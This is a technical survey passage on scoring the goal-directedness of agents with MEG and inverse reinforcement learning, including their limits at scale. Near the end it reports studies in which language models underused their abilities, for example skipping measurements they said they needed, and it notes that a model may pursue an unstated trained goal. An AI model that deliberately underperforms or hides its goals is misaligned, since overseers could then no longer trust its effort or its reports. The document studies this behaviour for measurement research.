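Estimating the policy's expected utility, which is one part of computing a known-goal score, doesn't take more data as the number of states grows. If utility lies between 0 and 1, about 740 recorded trajectories are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The other part, working out how a soft-optimal agent would behave, is harder.

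In a world without chance, where the goal is simply to succeed or fail, even that half requires only one more number. If the observed policy succeeds with probability q and random actions succeed with probability p, the score is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For the corridor walker, q = 0.81 and p = 0.25, which gives 0.69, as before. The observer can estimate p by acting at random and counting successes, without storing a state table or solving a planning problem. But harder goals need more trials. Random actions reach the end of the eleven-cell corridor once in 1,024 attempts. If a policy that always succeeds has a score of 37.8 nats, the observer would need about 10¹⁶ random attempts to see one success.

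## How far do the methods reach beyond gridworlds?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied MEG, or Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, to an environment larger than those in the original papers. The largest for MEG was CliffWorld, which has 40 squares. IRL uses mostly the same computations, and researchers have applied it to road networks and simulated robots, often by replacing exact steps with learned ones. The same replacements would work for scoring goal-directedness, but they would change what the score means.

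### Replacing exact steps with learned ones

Soft value iteration needs a table with an entry for every state-action pair. Soft Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. After each action in the environment, the program adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the reward received plus the soft value of the next state, which it computes from the network's current estimates. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to output action probabilities directly. They suit continuous actions, such as motor torque, where the sum in the log-sum-exp becomes an integral.

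Rollouts, which are trial runs of a policy, can be used to estimate expected utilities. A neural network can supply the utilities, as it did in the CliffWorld experiments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that differentiable utility functions may help MEG scale.

Every new value of β and every update of the utility function now requires training a planner. At an hour per training run, 20 values of β would take most of a day and 1,000 utility updates would take six weeks. Continuing to train the previous planner is faster than starting over, but the planner may then still be partly fitted to earlier versions of the utility function.

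### What the errors do to the score

Suppose a learned planner for the three-cell corridor has found that going right from cell 2 leads to reward, but hasn't yet passed this value back to the first move. The planner then predicts the first move no better than chance. As a result, the same walker, which goes right with probability 0.9, scores 0.33 nats instead of 0.69.

The update rule for β also stops working. It raises β whenever the observed policy outperforms the model. This model never succeeds more than half the time, because it gets the first move right only half the time, while the walker succeeds 81% of the time. The rule therefore keeps raising β without limit, and by β = 10 the model predicts the walker's actions less accurately than random guessing does, with a gain of −0.28. With a learned planner, choosing the β that maximizes the log-probability of the observed actions is safer.

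An under-trained planner can also make the score too high. The accuracy formula for MEG subtracts W, the largest value that any policy can achieve for β × expected utility + entropy. If a program substitutes the value that its half-trained planner achieves, it subtracts too little:

| Calculation for the corridor walker at β = 2.55 | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Exact planner | 0.69 |
| Half-trained planner, using the probabilities it gives to the walker's moves | 0.33 |
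| Half-trained planner, using its own value in place of W | 1.10 |

The last figure is impossible, because even the walker's true policy gains only 0.74 over random guessing. Using the probabilities of the observed moves at least keeps the result below 0.74.

With a learned planner, the score is only an approximate lower bound on MEG. A network that doesn't take the number of remaining moves as input may learn to prefer moving right everywhere, including in cell 1 with one move left, where the goal gives no reason to. This mistake happens to match the walker's habit, so it could raise the score to 0.74.

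Searching over goals biases the best score upward. Suppose none of the candidate goals predicts the behaviour better than chance, and each estimated score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 20 candidates will score 0.19 on average, which matches the score of the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best of 1,000 will average 0.32. To remove this bias, one can retrain the planner for the highest-scoring goal and score it on fresh trajectories.

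### How far IRL has scaled

The largest published example, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), still uses a finite MDP. It infers travellers' preferences from their routes on a road network with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn. Because outcomes are deterministic and few turns are possible from any segment, the method can plan without a learned value function.

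Even so, ordinary soft value iteration was too slow, because information about the destination travels only one segment per sweep. The team instead started from the value of the best route, which a shortest-path search finds quickly. Their algorithm then runs soft value iteration for H steps and assumes that the traveller takes the best route after that. With H = 0, the model traveller never deviates from the best route, and with unlimited H, the method becomes standard maximum entropy IRL. The team also divided the world into regions with separate reward models. Worldwide, the model exactly matched 49.6% of driving routes, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed method.

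The results also show that a reward model can get much better at predicting route probabilities while barely improving at choosing the right route. In a smaller set of cities, maximum entropy IRL with a sparse linear reward matched 49.2% of driving routes. Adding a neural network raised this to only 50.1% but reduced the average negative log-likelihood from 26.7 to 2.9. A goal-directedness score depends on these log-probabilities, so a reward model that is good enough for navigation could still give a very misleading score.

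For robots, the state is usually a list of continuous positions and velocities, so neural networks have to replace the tables. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns from recordings alone and outperforms earlier methods that do the same on MuJoCo, a standard simulator for robot movement. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers the reward in a separate final stage, so it doesn't have to alternate between reward and policy updates. On a maze task and a simulated kitchen, policies trained on its rewards were the best or close to it in most settings. On two higher-dimensional tasks, pushing a block and turning a pen with a robotic hand, the paper tests only whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. Computing a goal-directedness score requires much more than that, because it needs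 the probability of each action.

With continuous actions, the score also has no upper limit. If a program divides a steering angle into 10 settings, a perfect prediction gains 2.3 nats per decision over random guessing. With 1,000 settings it gains 6.9, and the gain grows without limit as the settings get finer. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for finite sets of actions and note that it may depend on how fine the description is.

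Adversarial IRL trains two networks against each other. One generates behaviour, and the other learns to tell it apart from the recordings and supplies the reward. This avoids solving the planning problem fully for every reward, but training can be unstable. Scoring with the generator's action probabilities would also give a high score to a good imitation of aimless but regular behaviour, because the generator learns to imitate the system's behaviour whether or not a goal explains it. One would instead have to freeze the learned reward, train a new planner on it without access to the recordings, and score that planner's predictions.

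### Access to the environment

A learned planner has to try out different policies, which is easy in a simulator. For a content recommender, this would mean testing other recommendation policies on real users or relying on simulated ones.

A scoring program could estimate the transition probabilities once and reuse them for every candidate goal, provided that its exploration reached the states that matter for each. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes a similar IRL method, which first explores the environment and collects data on the expert, and can then evaluate any given reward function without further interaction.

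Logs show the consequences only of actions that the system took. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) assumes that the observed policy gives every action a positive probability. In a thousand recordings, the 0.9 walker makes about a hundred left moves from its starting cell, which is more than enough, but a walker that errs once in 10,000 moves would probably make none. Logs therefore reveal least about the alternatives when a system pursues its goal most reliably, and those are the systems that should score highest.

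The same paper gives a formula for the trivial fit that action-dependent rewards allow. Setting the reward to the logarithm of the observed action probability reproduces the policy exactly. In the corridor, the reward would be −0.11 for moving right and −2.30 for moving left in every cell. All soft values are then zero, so the future has no influence on the model's choices, and the walker gets the full 0.74 even though the reward only describes how it already acts. The paper selects a single reward by adding a normalisation, such as zero reward for a reference action. This helps with interpreting rewards but not with scoring, because any policy that gives every action some probability still gets a perfect fit.

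Economists have a shortcut that avoids repeated planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) connects maximum causal entropy IRL with methods from economics that gain efficiency by approximating the soft value function. One of these, the conditional choice probability method, assumes that the agent will keep behaving as observed. The observer evaluates the observed policy once, recording the expected utility and entropy that follow each action, and can then try any value of β without planning again. For the corridor walker this gives 0.70 instead of 0.69. The result is close here, but it isn't a lower bound, because the model's behaviour depends partly on the policy it is supposed to predict.

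Other agents add a further difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that compete for the same cheese, each choosing its move based on what the other may do. They argue that this mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to compute, because the time needed to find an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is an obstacle to deriving both mice's behaviour from their goals. But to score one mouse, an observer can treat the other's known policy as part of the environment, which leaves an ordinary planning problem. This doesn't work if the second mouse changes its policy in response to the first, for example by learning to anticipate it.

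### Predicting goals without planning

Amortised inference does the heavy computation in advance, by training a network on many trajectories with known goals. The network then predicts the goal of a new trajectory in a single pass. Xu and Rivera's classifiers apply the same idea to whole policies.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a network on simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian has stable preferences among 24 destinations and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. It picks a destination and takes a nearly shortest path there. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from its earlier trips, then combines these estimates with the partial path of the current trip to predict the destination. The network was trained on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians, labelled with their true preferences,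 beliefs and destinations.

The researchers compared the network with Bayesian inverse planning, which combines how often the pedestrian had visited each destination with how well the current path leads towards it. The table gives the percentage of trips for which each method's top choice was correct. Random guessing would be correct 4% of the time.

| Test trips | Network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
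| Same pedestrians, half the path | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| Same pedestrians, full path | 55.6 | 93.1 |
| New pedestrians, half the path | 36.1 | 40.4 |

The network's lead in the first row is too small to mean much with 480 test trips, and it disappears for new pedestrians. With the full path, inverse planning does much better because it has an accurate model of how the pedestrians move, and the path ends at the destination. The network averages over all the points of the path, which reduces the influence of the last one.

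These figures measure how well the methods identify a goal when there is one. Every simulated pedestrian is heading for one of the 24 destinations, and the network divides all of its probability among those destinations. It would do the same for the path of someone wandering at random. The network has no goal-free baseline and doesn't compute the probability of the path under any goal, so it outputs neither of the quantities that a score compares.

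Such a network could still shorten the search. If it selected the five most likely destinations, an exact planner could score those and skip the other 19. The best of the five scores would be a lower bound on the best of all 24, however bad the network was, and a good network would make the bound tight.

### Comparing language models with their own capabilities

MacDermott and colleagues note that a language model's text is a poor target for MEG because it consists of the model's own actions. Two studies have instead given language models a task in a small simulated world, where success depends on the state the model brings about.

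*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* asks how much of its ability a model uses. The researchers gave models three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and four tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
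- Cognitive effort: divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The heights are given, and the model only has to state its answer.
- Plan and execute: build those two towers, with a 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do the same without being told the heights.

They also tested each component skill separately, such as estimating one block's height. A simulation then combined these results to predict how well the model would do if it used its skills fully. For the two-block tower, the simulation adds errors from the separate height test to the true heights, picks the two blocks that seem tallest, and records the height of the resulting tower. It repeats this ten thousand times instead of solving a planning problem. The method needs no transition probabilities, but the researchers had to supply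 the strategy themselves, so it suits only tasks that divide naturally into known parts.

Suppose the blocks measure 10, 9.5 and 7 centimetres. A random pair totals 17.67 on average, and the best pair totals 19.5. If the model measures well enough to find the best pair 90% of the time and the second-best otherwise, its potential is 19.25. A model that averages 18.5 in the actual task then scores (18.5 − 17.67)/(19.25 − 17.67), or about 0.53. MEG would compare the 18.5 only with random performance, so a weak model that reaches its potential can have a low MEG but a score of 1 here.

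The study tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

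The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures a stable property of a model. Gemini models generally did better when led through the same steps one by one in a single conversation, so long contexts didn't explain most of the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its skills would allow.

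The score is reliable only if the subtasks bring out a model's full ability. If a model makes little effort even when measuring a single block, the simulation underestimates its potential and the score comes out too high. The researchers also excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened mainly with smaller models and may have made their scores too high. The score also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be successfully pursuing a different goal it was trained on, such as keeping its answers short.

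### A language model's map of its grid

Arghal and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with shortest paths through square grids. They used five grid sizes from 7 to 15 squares across and six wall densities, from open floor to full mazes, with ten grids for each combination. They ran A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising routes first, instead of value iteration. A* finds the best moves but doesn't supply the graded probabilities of a soft-optimal policy, so they reported how often the model moved optimally, how random its moves were, and how far they differed from an optimal policy.

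The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Its accuracy didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped start and goal. If every square had exactly one best move, an agent model with a fitted error rate would beat random guessing by about 1.2 nats per move on the smallest grids and 0.6 on the largest. The grids have at most 225 squares, so an exact MEG would be easy to compute.

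In another test, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the model's non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. A search over utility functions might assign some value to the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

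To check whether the model's mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid, they then trained a small network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the model's own position and the goal near their true locations but showed the walls only vaguely. Running the path search on this decoded map gives the moves that would be best if the map were right. Orseau and colleagues' gridworld experiments leave out this kind of planning, which uses the agent's own beliefs.

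| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Full mazes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs, not a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures. The average is weaker evidence than it looks, because any given move on an open grid is optimal for nearly half of all possible goal positions. Many mistakes would therefore be optimal on a wrong map by chance. On grids with few walls, the share was 88%, which is more convincing.

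The decoded map also predicts the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid does. This may be partly because the researchers had to pick a single goal square when the probe's output was spread over several. When they allowed the three, five or ten most likely positions, the map accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal regardless of where the model represents the goal. A score that penalised this flexibility, as Orseau and colleagues' average over goals does, would give a fairer comparison.

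It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. Changing a single layer's activations at the positions the probe reads did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once at the tokens that describe the grid or those just before the model's answer.
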